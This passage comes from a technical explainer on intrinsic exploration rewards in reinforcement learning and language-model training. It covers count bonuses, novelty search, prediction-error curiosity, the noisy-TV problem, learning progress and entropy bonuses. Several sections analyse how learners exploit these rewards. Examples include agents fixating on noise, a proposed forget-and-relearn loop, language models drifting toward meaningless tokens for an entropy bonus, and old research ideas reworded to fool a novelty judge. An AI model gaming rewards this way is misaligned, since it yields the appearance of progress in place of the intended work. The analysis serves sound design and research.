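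b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s)

where φ(s) is the network's embedding of the state and C summarises the embeddings from earlier in the episode. The bonus is large when φ(s) points in a direction that few earlier embeddings did. (If every state has a direction of its own, the formula reduces to roughly 1/N.) This method set a new record across 16 MiniHack tasks. Its weakness is that the network may also ignore important things that the learner can't control, such as an approaching monster.

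Even a sensible description doesn't guarantee that the learner finds out anything useful. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, imagine a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup, the learner makes a permanent choice. It can inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but turns off the display. Or it can play with the display, which shows random digits and colours according to a rule the learner already knows. There are only four possible readings, so the description isn't too fine.

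Viteri and colleagues prove that in any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. After an inspection, almost every reading is zero, and the bonus for zero keeps shrinking. The display spreads the readings over several values, so the bonus for each one shrinks more slowly. Over a long run, a learner that keeps pressing one of the buttons earns about 1.7 times as much bonus as one that inspected. Making the bonus ignore whatever the learner can't control wouldn't help, because the display responds to the buttons. The proof covers only policies that maximise the bonus exactly, so a real learner might still inspect the machine a few times during training before settling on the display.

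### Why no fixed reward can require variety

A count bonus shrinks as the learner collects it. The first step into a room earns 1, and the same step earns 0.71 the next time. This changing reward makes learning harder, so a designer might look for a fixed reward, based only on the current state and action, that still produces varied behaviour.

No such reward can make varied behaviour the only best choice. As Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, point out, any fixed reward in a finite problem has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same state. The reason is easy to see with two doors. Suppose the learner faces them again and again, the left door earns L, the right door earns R, and the learner goes left with probability p. Its average reward is

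pL + (1 − p)R

The average reward changes linearly with p, so if L and R differ, the best policy is either always left or always right. If they are equal, every p is equally good. No values of L and R therefore make an even split the only best policy. The same is true of larger problems, because the average reward is always a weighted sum of the time the learner spends on each state and action.

Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 0 for the two doors if the learner always goes left, 0.47 if it goes left 90% of the time, and 1 if it splits its visits evenly. No fixed reward produces a curve that peaks in the middle like this.

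This result still allows varied movement. A deterministic policy can walk a circuit through twenty rooms, because each room is a different state and can call for a different action. The problem arises when the learner should vary its response to the same state, as when a language model gets "Name a tree" in a fresh conversation. Whatever fixed scores the designer gives to trees, always naming one top-scoring tree is optimal. The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model does produce a mixture of answers, but only because it depends on the policy's own probabilities and so isn't a fixed reward.

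### Putting the record in the state

If the policy has access to the record of past visits, the first and second visits to a room are different states. The reward for each state is then fixed again, so ordinary methods apply. Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave the policy the visit counts as an extra input. In one maze, the goal was 75 coordinated actions away, and learners without a bonus never reached it. Three learning algorithms came close to perfect scores, but only when they received the counts as well as the bonus. One of the three had a built-in memory and could in principle have kept its own tally, but it also did better with the counts.

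The comparison with DeRL, which trains separate policies for exploring and for doing the task, is less clear. With the learning algorithm DQN, visible counts scored 0.42 and DeRL 0.10 on the hardest of five versions of a task, but DeRL scored higher on the second-easiest version, 0.95 to 0.78. With another algorithm, A2C, visible counts did worse than DeRL on four of the five versions.

This approach makes the problem much larger. In a building with ten rooms, the learner's position has ten possible values. If the state also includes which rooms the learner has visited, it has up to 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 possible values, and counting the visits to each room produces far more. Creus Castanyer and colleagues expect neural networks to handle many states better than a shifting reward.

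A deterministic policy that can see the record of its past visits can still vary its behavior, for instance by always going to the nearest unvisited room. It can even do better than a random policy. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) study learners that should cover their surroundings evenly within a single attempt. They prove that a deterministic policy that uses its history can always achieve the best result, while policies that look only at the current state generally can't. For example, a learner that chooses between the two doors by coin flip splits ten visits evenly only about 25% of the time, while one that remembers its last choice can alternate and succeed every time. But they also prove that finding the best history-dependent policy is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method.

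### Scoring the whole spread of visits

The alternative is to leave the state alone and change the goal. Instead of adding up rewards for separate visits, the designer scores how the learner spreads its visits. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, use the entropy

H(d) = −Σ d(s) log d(s)

where d(s) is the share of its time that the learner spends in state s. The score is highest when the learner spends equal time everywhere.

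Ordinary reinforcement learning can't maximise this directly, so Hazan and colleagues turn it into a series of ordinary problems:

1. Measure where the current policy spends its time.
2. Give each state a reward of roughly −log d(s), so that rarely visited states earn the most.
3. Train a new policy on that reward, which stays fixed for the round.
4. Add the new policy to a collection with a small weight, and repeat using the visits of the whole collection.

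If the policies in the collection go through the left door 90% of the time, the left door now earns a reward of about 0.11 and the right door about 2.30, so the next policy always goes right. The method produces the whole collection, and at the start of each run the learner draws one policy from it at random and follows it to the end. Zahavy and colleagues generalise the method to many other goals that depend on the spread of visits, including copying an expert and learning a set of distinct skills. This wider family is called convex reinforcement learning.

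The guarantee applies to the average over the collection. The last policy may always go right, so a designer who keeps only the final network could end up with a learner as repetitive as the first one. The collection can also reach the maximum if half of its runs always go left and the other half always go right. That may be good enough for a language model meant to give different users different answers, but it doesn't work for a robot that has to search a building in a single run.

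Viteri and colleagues give an example where this goes wrong. In a small problem with one unknown fact to discover, every policy that maximizes visit entropy goes to a randomly chosen state that reveals nothing and stays there. The visits are well spread across runs, but the learner doesn't explore much in any single run.

### Novelty search

Most of these bonuses exist to help a learner with some other task. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, dropped the task reward altogether. Their method, novelty search, evolves a population of programs. In the maze experiments, each program was a small neural network that steered a simulated robot, and the description of its behaviour was simply the place where the robot ended up. The search works like this:

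1. Run every network in the maze and note where its robot stops.
2. Find the k stopping places nearest to it, among the current population and an archive of earlier robots. The novelty score is the average distance to them, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).
3. Add the network's stopping place to the archive if its score is high enough.
4. Copy the highest-scoring networks with small random changes, and start again.

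If the three nearest stopping places are 2, 3 and 4 units away, the novelty score with k = 3 is 3. The distance to the exit does not affect the score.

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with the obvious alternative of rewarding robots for finishing close to the exit. The mazes were deceptive, with dead ends near the exit that didn't lead to it. On the easier maze, novelty search found a solution with far fewer trials. On the harder one, it succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 of 40 for rewarding closeness. They also report that novelty search did better at making a simulated two-legged robot walk.

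Novelty search escapes dead ends because a robot that stops where many others have stopped scores very little. Its success also depended heavily on describing each robot by where it stopped. The exit is a place, so a search that keeps reaching new places will eventually find it. If the description had been the number of turns the robot made, the search would have been much less likely to cover the maze.

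A later theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, argues that in the long run the method behaves like drawing behaviours uniformly at random. This samples behaviours far more evenly than drawing networks at random, because most random networks would drive straight into the nearest wall. But it also means that the search has no preference for useful behaviours. If one behaviour in a hundred solves the problem, as in a maze divided into a 10 × 10 grid, a uniform search needs about a hundred draws on average. If behaviours are described by six features with ten values each, finding a single solution among the million combinations would take about a million draws. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty search with an objective, also lists large search spaces as a weakness.

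Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) suggest that novelty search remains useful after it has reached the edges of the behaviour space. They hypothesise that it keeps favouring networks whose offspring behave in many different ways, which would make the population better able to adapt. But Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, expects that learners would drop behaviours that help them survive in favour of newer ones. Neither idea is firmly established, though Bailey's follows directly from the scoring rule, which gives an old behaviour no reward for being useful.

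### Which past counts?

Novelty relative to a learner's own past can be measured against everything since training began or only against the current episode. The bonus shrinks over time if the record covers all of training, whereas a record that resets each episode lets the learner earn the full bonus for repeating the same route every time. The dolphin trainers used both kinds of record, comparing Hou's behavior with all her earlier sessions and Leo's with only the current one.

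*A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) combined a whole-training bonus with an episodic one. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement, but multiplying them set a new record on MiniHack. The suggested explanation is that the bonuses differ in scale. Once the whole-training bonus has shrunk to 0.01, adding it to an episodic bonus of 1 makes hardly any difference. When the two are multiplied, halving the whole-training bonus still halves the combined bonus, however small it has become.

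Novelty search can either keep an archive or compare each robot only with the current population. Without an archive, the population could drift from the left side of the maze to the right and back again, and each move would count as new. *BR-NS* (2021) reviews earlier attempts to do without the archive and concludes that archives give more reliable novelty scores and more even coverage.

The designer can also use a language model's current probabilities as the record, rewarding answers that the model is unlikely to give. Common answers lose their bonus, as they do with a record of everything the model has produced in training. But current probabilities don't keep track of past answers, so if training makes "oak" rare, it starts to earn a bonus again.

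### A frozen model as the record

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, rewarded a language model for surprising an earlier copy of itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to imitate worked solutions to logic puzzles, froze a copy, and then trained the model further on the puzzles with reinforcement learning. Neither stage included mathematics problems, but the main test was whether the model got better at hard mathematics.

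The surprise score of an answer y is

s(y) = average of −log π_ref(token) over the 100 least probable tokens in y

where π_ref is the frozen copy, and a token is a word or part of a word. They didn't use all the tokens because the answers were about 25,000 tokens long and consisted mostly of predictable text, so whole-answer averages were nearly identical. Using the 100 least probable tokens made the differences between answers 10 to 15 times larger. For correct answers only, the reward becomes

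R = R_base + 0.1 · z

where z is the number of standard deviations by which s(y) differs from the average of the correct answers to the same puzzle, limited to between −2 and 2. A correct answer can therefore gain or lose at most 0.2.

Maniparambil and colleagues gave the model 32 attempts at each of 100 hard olympiad-style problems. It solved 23 of them at least once before reinforcement learning, 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 36 after reinforcement learning with the bonus. The success rate on a single attempt hardly changed (2.8% without the bonus and 3.2% with it), so the bonus seems to have widened the range of problems the model could sometimes solve without making it more reliable.

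The improvement from 29 to 36 is weaker evidence than it looks. The two models solved 20 problems in common, the bonus model alone solved another 16, and the ordinary model alone solved another 9. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. The reported version of the bonus model was also the one that did best on mathematics. Results on the training puzzles were mixed. The bonus model solved 46% of the Bridges puzzles, against 79.5% for the ordinary model, and 66.7% of the Pattern puzzles, against 53.5%.

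Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's tendency to try ideas and abandon them. Ordinary reinforcement learning had cut tentative guesses by 70% and backtracking by 80%. The bonus restored backtracking to its earlier level and guessing part of the way. Sixteen problems were solved only by the model trained with the bonus, but just three of its 24 successful attempts at them contained the sequences of guessing and backtracking the researchers were looking for. The bonus seems to preserve these habits, but it's less clear that they explain the extra solutions.

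They chose a frozen reference because a moving one would drift towards whatever the model was already doing well, so the push for variety would weaken as training went on. This is reasonable, but freezing creates another problem. A given answer gets the same surprise score throughout training, so the score is a fixed reward, and the result about fixed rewards applies to it. A model that always gave the most surprising correct answer would have the highest possible surprise score but no variety. Comparing answers within a group doesn't solve this, because the most surprising answer in the group still gains the most. The bonus rewards difference from the starting model, which encourages variety early in training but doesn't guarantee it later.

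### The published literature as the record

The natural record to compare a research idea against is everything anyone has published. No judge can hold all of it, so in practice the record is whatever the judge knows or can find. An idea then scores as novel if it is new or if the judge has missed the earlier version.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, measured how often the second case occurs. They gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by AI systems and asked them to look specifically for plagiarism. The experts judged that 24% of the documents paraphrased the methods of existing work or borrowed from it significantly. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching these cases, since the wording can be new even when the idea is not. A reviewer who is only rating how original a proposal seems has no particular reason to look for its source.

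Automatic judges make cruder mistakes. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, tested a system that generates research ideas and checks their novelty by searching for related papers. The system classed several familiar ideas as new, including micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard technique for training neural networks. Beel and colleagues blame the system's simple keyword searches.

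These errors all make ideas look more original than they are. The judge marks an idea as old when it finds an earlier paper, so missing a paper can only make the idea look newer. When people use such scores only to rank ideas, some old ones get through. If the scores became a training reward, the model would get a higher reward whenever it described an old idea in terms that the judge's search didn't match, and training would make such descriptions more common.

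## Unpredictability and surprise

A reward for unpredictability compares what happens with a forecast rather than with a record of the past. The designer has to choose whether the learner's actions or the events that follow them should be unpredictable.

### Acting unpredictably and seeking the unpredictable

Entropy measures how evenly a learner spreads its visits, and it also measures how hard its choices are to predict. In state s, the entropy of the policy is

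H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

summed over the possible actions. With natural logarithms, four equally likely actions give log 4 ≈ 1.39. An entropy bonus is an extra reward proportional to this number.

Surprise is about the world. The learner has a model f that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its reward is the size of the error:

r = ‖f(s, a) − s′‖²

where s′ is the state that actually follows.

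A learner's actions can be unpredictable even when nothing it observes surprises it, and the reverse is also possible. If it wanders at random among four rooms it already knows completely, nobody can predict where it will go next, but nothing it finds there will surprise it. If it always presses the button on a coin-tossing machine, its actions are predictable, but it can't predict how the coin will land. So an entropy bonus makes the learner's behaviour more random, while a reward for surprise sends it to places it doesn't understand.

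### Curiosity as prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built a widely copied version of the reward for surprise. At each step:

1. A network turns the current observation into an embedding, φ(s).
2. The policy chooses an action, and a forward model predicts the embedding of the next observation.
3. The learner acts, observes what happens and earns (η/2)‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖², where φ̂(s′) is the prediction and η sets the scale.
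4. Training adjusts the forward model to make that error smaller next time.
5. Training adjusts the policy to make actions with large errors more likely.

The last two steps work against each other. After the agent has gone down a corridor enough times, the forward model predicts it well, so the reward shrinks and the policy gets more reward by going somewhere else.

Pathak and colleagues predict embeddings because predicting pixels would reward a learner for watching things that don't affect it. In their example, a learner watching leaves move in a breeze would stay curious about them forever, because it can never predict where each leaf will be. To avoid this, they train the embedding with the same action-guessing method that Henaff and colleagues later used, which tends to exclude details like the leaves' movement.

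*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this reward by itself in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, with no score or other task reward during training. Learners using Pathak and colleagues' embedding still scored more than a randomly acting player in 75% of the Atari games. In Super Mario Bros., the learner discovered 11 levels in a larger training run. When one curious learner controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator.

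Curiosity works well in Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, because every hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks to predict. Losing all its lives would return the learner to the familiar full wall. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers make the next unfamiliar thing worth reaching, so seeking novelty often raises the score. In a few games it didn't, and the curious learner could do worse than random play.

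### The noisy television

Suppose a machine flips a fair coin and shows 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The best forecast is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the squared error is always 0.25. (A forecast of 0.7 would have an average squared error of 0.29.) A second machine alternates between 1 and 0. The learner starts by forecasting 0.5 for this machine as well, but it soon learns the pattern, and its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and then to 0.

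| Visit | Coin: error | Coin: fall in error | Pattern: error | Pattern: fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total after 100 visits | 25 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

When the reward is prediction error, the coin yields more than 80 times as much reward as the pattern over a hundred visits, even though the learner has nothing left to learn from the coin. The pattern yields more if the learner is rewarded for the fall in error instead, and that reward stops once the learner has understood the pattern.

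Researchers call this the noisy television problem, after a screen of static that a curious learner would watch forever. It was a common thought experiment in 2018, when Burda and colleagues tested it in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The learner started in the room furthest from the goal and earned a single point for reaching it. It could move forward, turn 15 degrees either way or do nothing. It never found the goal without curiosity, but typically learned to reach it every time when curiosity was added.

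They then put a television in the maze and gave the learner an extra action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though some learners did reach the goal consistently after long enough training. These learners had a task reward to draw them away from the television, which a learner driven by curiosity alone would not have.

This can happen without a television. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes a natural case in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and very few points. The experiment used "sticky actions", a standard setting in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. A curious learner ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it couldn't predict whether one more step would take it across, so its prediction error never went away. It finished with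 an average score of 400, while a learner with no exploration bonus scored 2,497.

*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner playing Bank Heist, a game in which the player robs banks in a maze. The learner kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite. The banks move at random on each entry, and the learner couldn't predict when the dynamite would go off.

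An agent can also get stuck on something that isn't random but is very hard to predict. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) gives the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but where each one will land is so hard to predict that the robot could keep playing with them and ignore every other object.

### Predicting something that has no noise

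In their second paper, Burda and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by changing what the learner has to predict. Their method, random network distillation, uses a network whose weights are random and never change. A second network learns to predict the first one's output for the current screen. The same screen always produces the same output, so there is nothing random to predict. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the learner sees more like them, so rewarding it is closer to rewarding novelty than rewarding surprise.

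Random network distillation averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 4,753 for an average human, and the best version often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level. But it has the same weakness as counting visits with too fine a description. If a television shows a different picture every time, every picture is unfamiliar. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave the learner in a simple grid world an action that replaced about half of its view with random values, random network distillation explored poorly.

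### Drawn to danger

Burda and colleagues also noticed that once the same learner had collected all the points it could reliably get in Montezuma's Revenge, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game.

They tentatively suggest that dangerous situations are hard to get into and therefore rare in the learner's experience. If so, the danger attracted the learner because it was unfamiliar, not because the skull moved randomly. The dynamite in Bank Heist is a better example of unpredictability itself attracting a learner.

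Burda and colleagues also let the exploration reward continue after "game over", which probably mattered because a learner that died lost only the time it took to get back. They argue that people explore games this way, attempting a risky jump to a secret room because they can always start again. But the learners in their 54 environments had the same arrangement and learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to an opening scene they could already predict. Neither group had any concept of danger, and whether they were careful or reckless depended on which screens were still unfamiliar.

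### Discounting the noise

The other repairs keep the forecast and try to separate error that more experience would remove from error that it wouldn't. (The technical terms are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.) Mavor-Parker and colleagues have the network predict how wrong it will be, and then subtract that from the reward:

r = ‖s′ − μ̂‖² − λ · (predicted variance)

where μ̂ is the predicted next state and λ sets the size of the discount. For the coin, the network learns to predict a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so with λ = 1 the reward is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

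This assumes that the network can separate noise from errors that more training would remove. The network is trained to minimise the squared error divided by the predicted variance, plus the logarithm of that variance. For a given squared error, this sum is smallest when the predicted variance equals the squared error. So while the network still predicts 0.5 for the alternating machine, training pushes the predicted variance towards the value it would have for a coin flip, and the reward disappears before the network has learned the pattern. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that a clean separation is not guaranteed, and that variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar places, where exploration needs them.

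Their method still did well. When they added an action to Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders that replaced the screen with a random photograph, it was the only method they tested that wasn't seriously harmed. But its performance depended on its settings. In an early version of the grid-world experiment, changing one parameter from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of new states the learner found beside a television from 92 to 5. In Bank Heist, the learner discovered that the police don't chase a player who robs no banks, so it left the banks alone and explored the maze very effectively.

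### Separating noise from novelty in hindsight

*Curiosity in Hindsight* (Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues, 2022) proposes rewarding a learner for outcomes it can't explain in hindsight. The paper gives the example of betting that a hidden die will land on six, and losing. You couldn't have predicted this, but afterwards you can work out that the die must have landed on one to five, which explains the loss. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain it even afterwards.

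After each step, one network uses what happened to produce z, a summary of the hidden randomness. A second network reconstructs the outcome from the old state, the action and z, and any remaining error earns a reward. If z were simply a copy of the outcome, nothing would ever be surprising, so a second term in the reward measures how much z depends on the state and the action, and training reduces this dependence. For the coin, z can be "heads", because the result has nothing to do with what the learner did. But whether the alternating machine's light comes on depends on whether it was on before, so z can't be "the light came on" and the learner has to find the pattern instead.

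Jarrett and colleagues prove that the reward vanishes once the networks are optimal, provided they can represent the world correctly. The method also needs a third network to estimate how much z depends on the state and action, and in practice that estimate is approximate.

They added the idea to BYOL-Explore, an existing curiosity method, and tested both versions in a small maze where doing nothing filled the screen with random pixels. The original agent repeatedly did nothing. The new one explored as well as it had without the noise, though these results come from only three runs. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game score, the original made almost no progress, while the new version reached most of the rooms.

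### Asking several models

Pathak and colleagues train several forward models and use the variance of their predictions as the reward, so the learner is rewarded for going where the predictions differ. If three models of an unfamiliar machine predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the variance is 0.06. After many tosses of the coin, all three predict about 0.5, so the variance is close to zero even though each prediction is still wrong on every toss.

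The method assumes that the models disagree when they have too little data and agree when they have enough. To encourage this, Pathak and colleagues start their five models from different random weights and train each on a different random sample of the learner's experience. Either half of the assumption can fail. Jarrett and colleagues point out that models often converge on the same predictions too early, which removes the reward from places that the learner hasn't explored. And when noise takes many different forms, the models may take a very long time to agree on the average. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement kept the learner from being distracted by the television in their grid world but not in the video games, where the method did considerably worse with random pixels than with random photographs.

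Engineers still use the method. *InDRiVE* (2025) rewards a simulated car for reaching situations where its models make different predictions, so that the car can learn about driving before it has a task.

### Paying for learning progress

The comparison of the coin and the pattern suggests rewarding the fall in error directly. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) presents this old proposal as the learning progress hypothesis. A learner with this reward should work on whatever it is getting better at, then move on to something harder. A related idea, compression progress, treats finding shorter descriptions as the source of interest.

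Learning progress is difficult to measure. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to do it. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, offers one called learning progress monitoring.

The obvious approach is to keep the previous version of the forward model and compare its error with the current version's. Hou and colleagues instead train a second network, g, to estimate how large the previous version's error usually was for a given observation and action. The reward is

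r = g(o, a) − log(current error)

where g also works in logarithms. They prove that comparing with one particular earlier model can produce a negative reward even when the learner has learned something, whereas comparing with an expected error avoids this. The second network also makes the method cheaper than training a whole set of forward models.

Their other theorem is weaker than they claim. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of how much the model has learned, which would mean that more learning always earns a larger reward. They prove only that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and, under an extra condition, that one is zero exactly when the other is. A large reward could still come with a small gain. The proof also assumes simple bell-shaped noise that is independent from one step to the next.

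Hou and colleagues compared their method, which rewards learning progress, with six others: Pathak and colleagues' curiosity, model disagreement, random network distillation, Mavor-Parker and colleagues' noise discount, and two methods, EDT and EME, that reward distance from what the learner saw earlier in the episode. In the first test, a network had to predict one picture of a handwritten digit from another. A 0 always led to the same 0, and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. With learning progress, the rewards for both kinds of transition fell to about zero after about 150 steps. The noise discount took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured the random digits, while EDT continued to favour them.

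In a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit and no noise, agents rewarded for learning progress visited about 1,269 places, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited with EDT. Learning progress was the best method when one wall showed random pixels (1,434 places) and when standing still produced random photographs (1,340 places).

Its strengths and weaknesses are clearest in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The noisy version adds a control that replaces the learner's view with random numbers. The table gives the percentage of the car's possible states that each method reached, averaged over five runs.

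| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Model disagreement | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| EME | 89.2 | 32.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Noise discount | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction-error curiosity | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Under noise, prediction-error curiosity fell from nearly the best method to the worst. Learning progress lost the least performance, but four methods beat it when there was no noise. It beat model disagreement by six points under noise, but its results varied by about 15 points either way, so five runs are too few to tell which of the two is better.

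Hou and colleagues tested learning progress on three Atari games, each with and without noise, and it had the best score in four of the six cases. EME had the best score on ordinary Space Invaders but scored zero when noise was added. In Montezuma's Revenge, learning progress reached a meaningful score within 20 million steps, sooner than random network distillation. In a grid world with deadly lava, it did about as well as ordinary curiosity.

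The reward has some weaknesses that these tests weren't designed to find. Something learnable but slow to learn, like the bunch of keys, may show no progress for a long time, and until then the learner has no more reason to study it than static. The logarithm also makes the reward depend on the proportional reduction in error. Cutting the error from 0.25 to 0.05 earns log 5 ≈ 1.6, and so does cutting it from 0.00025 to 0.00005, so a learner could earn a lot by improving predictions that were already good enough.

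Forgetting could create a further loophole. Neural networks often get worse at things they haven't practised recently. If the forward model forgets a room while the learner is elsewhere, the learner isn't penalised for the lost accuracy, but it may be rewarded for learning the room again when it returns. In principle, it could cycle through a few rooms forever, forgetting and relearning each one. Hou and colleagues don't report this happening, and in Montezuma's Revenge their reward faded as exploration slowed, then rose again when the learner entered a new area.

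### Entropy bonuses in language models

An entropy bonus needs no forecast of the world. It adds a term to the training goal:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π)

where α sets the size of the bonus. In games this is routine. Hou and colleagues gave every method they compared an entropy bonus, with α at 0.03 in the maze and 0.001 in the Atari games. It stops the policy from settling on one action too early. A game has only a handful of actions, and one random move rarely ruins everything.

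A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, almost all of which are wrong at any given point. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 1, and training moves 1% of that probability elsewhere. If the 1% goes to one sensible alternative, the entropy rises to 0.056. If it is spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, the entropy rises to 0.171, about three times as much for the same shift in probability. Spreading probability over random tokens is therefore the easiest way to earn the bonus, because there are so many of them.

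Over a long answer, random tokens can add far more entropy than real variety does. A model that picks one of four plots at random and then writes a fixed story for each has a total entropy of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and a reader would notice the variety. A model that puts 1% of its probability on random tokens throughout a 1,000-token story has a total entropy of about 171. Its stories may all have the same plot, and its chance of finishing one without a random token is about 1 in 23,000.

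The same arithmetic suggests why such a bonus could be unstable. Suppose a correct 1,000-token answer earns 1, a single random token spoils it, and α is 0.001 for the total entropy. The policies would then earn roughly the following:

| Share of probability on random tokens | Reward for being correct | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 10% | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
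| 100% | 0 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

If a model's output becomes slightly more random, the model loses reward and training pulls it back. But once the output is so random that it earns no correctness reward, more randomness always increases the total reward. Making α a hundred times smaller removes this danger, because pure noise then earns only 0.115, but the four plots then earn about 0.00001, too little to have any effect. Dividing the bonus by the length of the answer doesn't help, because it shrinks both bonuses by the same factor.

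The usual penalty for drifting from the reference model counteracts this, because it already contains an entropy bonus:

−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · H(π) + β · E[log π_ref(y|x)]

The last term penalizes the model for words to which the reference model assigns low probability, so the penalty for random tokens exceeds the reward they bring. An additional entropy bonus shifts this balance toward improbable tokens. If two answers have the same reward, the best policy gives them probabilities proportional to π_ref raised to the power β/(α + β), which is the square root of π_ref when α equals β.

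Suppose the reference model answers "Name a tree" with oak 90% of the time and nine other trees 1.1% of the time each, and spreads the remaining 0.1% over 100,000 meaningless tokens. Taking square roots of these probabilities and renormalising gives oak 8%, the other nine trees 8% between them, and the meaningless tokens 84%. The designer wanted more birches and elms, but the bonus favours the rarest answers, which here are the meaningless tokens.

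A reward that reliably penalizes nonsense solves the problem for one-word answers. If α and β are both 0.05 and a real tree earns 1 more than a meaningless token, the exponential in the solution makes each meaningless token e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely. The meaningless tokens almost disappear, while the ten trees keep their more even spread. Long answers are harder to protect in this way, because a single score for the whole text has to outweigh the entropy of a thousand separate choices.

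Designers can also limit what the bonus covers. If it counts only the ten most probable tokens at each point, meaningless tokens earn no bonus. This assumes that all ten are acceptable, which is reasonable for the name of a tree but not for the next digit in a sum, where nine of them would be mistakes. Designers can instead apply the bonus only while entropy is below a target. That stops the bonus from increasing randomness indefinitely, but it doesn't determine whether the model reaches the target by varying its plots or by choosing odd words.

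The bonus that Maniparambil and colleagues gave for surprise, measured with a frozen copy of the model, creates a similar incentive because it depends on the least probable tokens in each answer. But only correct answers could earn the bonus, so a model couldn't increase its reward by giving up on correctness, as it could in the table above. It could still get a larger bonus by adding a hundred strange words to a correct solution.

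## Diversity within a set

An entropy bonus can reward a language model for random tokens even if all its stories have the same plot. A designer who wants different plots can instead sample several whole answers to one prompt and score how much they differ. This score applies to the set, but training makes individual answers more or less likely, so the designer has to decide how much of the score to assign to each one.

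### Dividing the credit

Suppose a model answers "Name a tree" four times, with oak, oak, oak and birch. If every answer receives the score of the whole set, the third oak gets the same score as the birch. Under GRPO, this shared bonus has no effect, because it raises each answer's reward and the group's average by the same amount.

The leave-one-out method pays each answer for what the set would lose without it:

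credit(i) = D(whole set) − D(set without answer i)

where D is the measure of diversity. If D counts the different names, the set scores 2. Removing an oak leaves the score at 2, so each oak earns 0. Removing the birch cuts it to 1, so the birch earns 1.

With two oaks and two birches, every answer earns 0, even though the group contains two different names. This does no harm over many groups, because an answer earns credit whenever no other answer in its group gives the same name, and that happens more often for rare names. If the model outputs oak 90% of the time and birch 10%, the other three answers include no birch 73% of the time and no oak only 0.1% of the time. Training therefore makes birch more likely until the two names are equally common.

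Chen and colleagues use this method with their determinant score. Subtracting the score of the other answers removes much of the noise that comes from crediting each answer with the others' variety. It doesn't change which answers training favours on average, because the subtracted score doesn't depend on the answer being credited.

### Four points on a line

Choosing D is harder. For example, a set might contain four stories whose endings each fall somewhere on a line from 0 (the bleakest) to 1 (the happiest). Most people would call evenly spaced endings (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) more diverse than two copies of each extreme (0, 0, 1 and 1). But the average distance between pairs, a very common measure, ranks the clumped set higher. The clumped set has four pairs at distance 1 and two at distance 0, which add up to 4. The evenly spaced set has three pairs at ⅓, two at ⅔ and one at 1, which add up to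 3.33.

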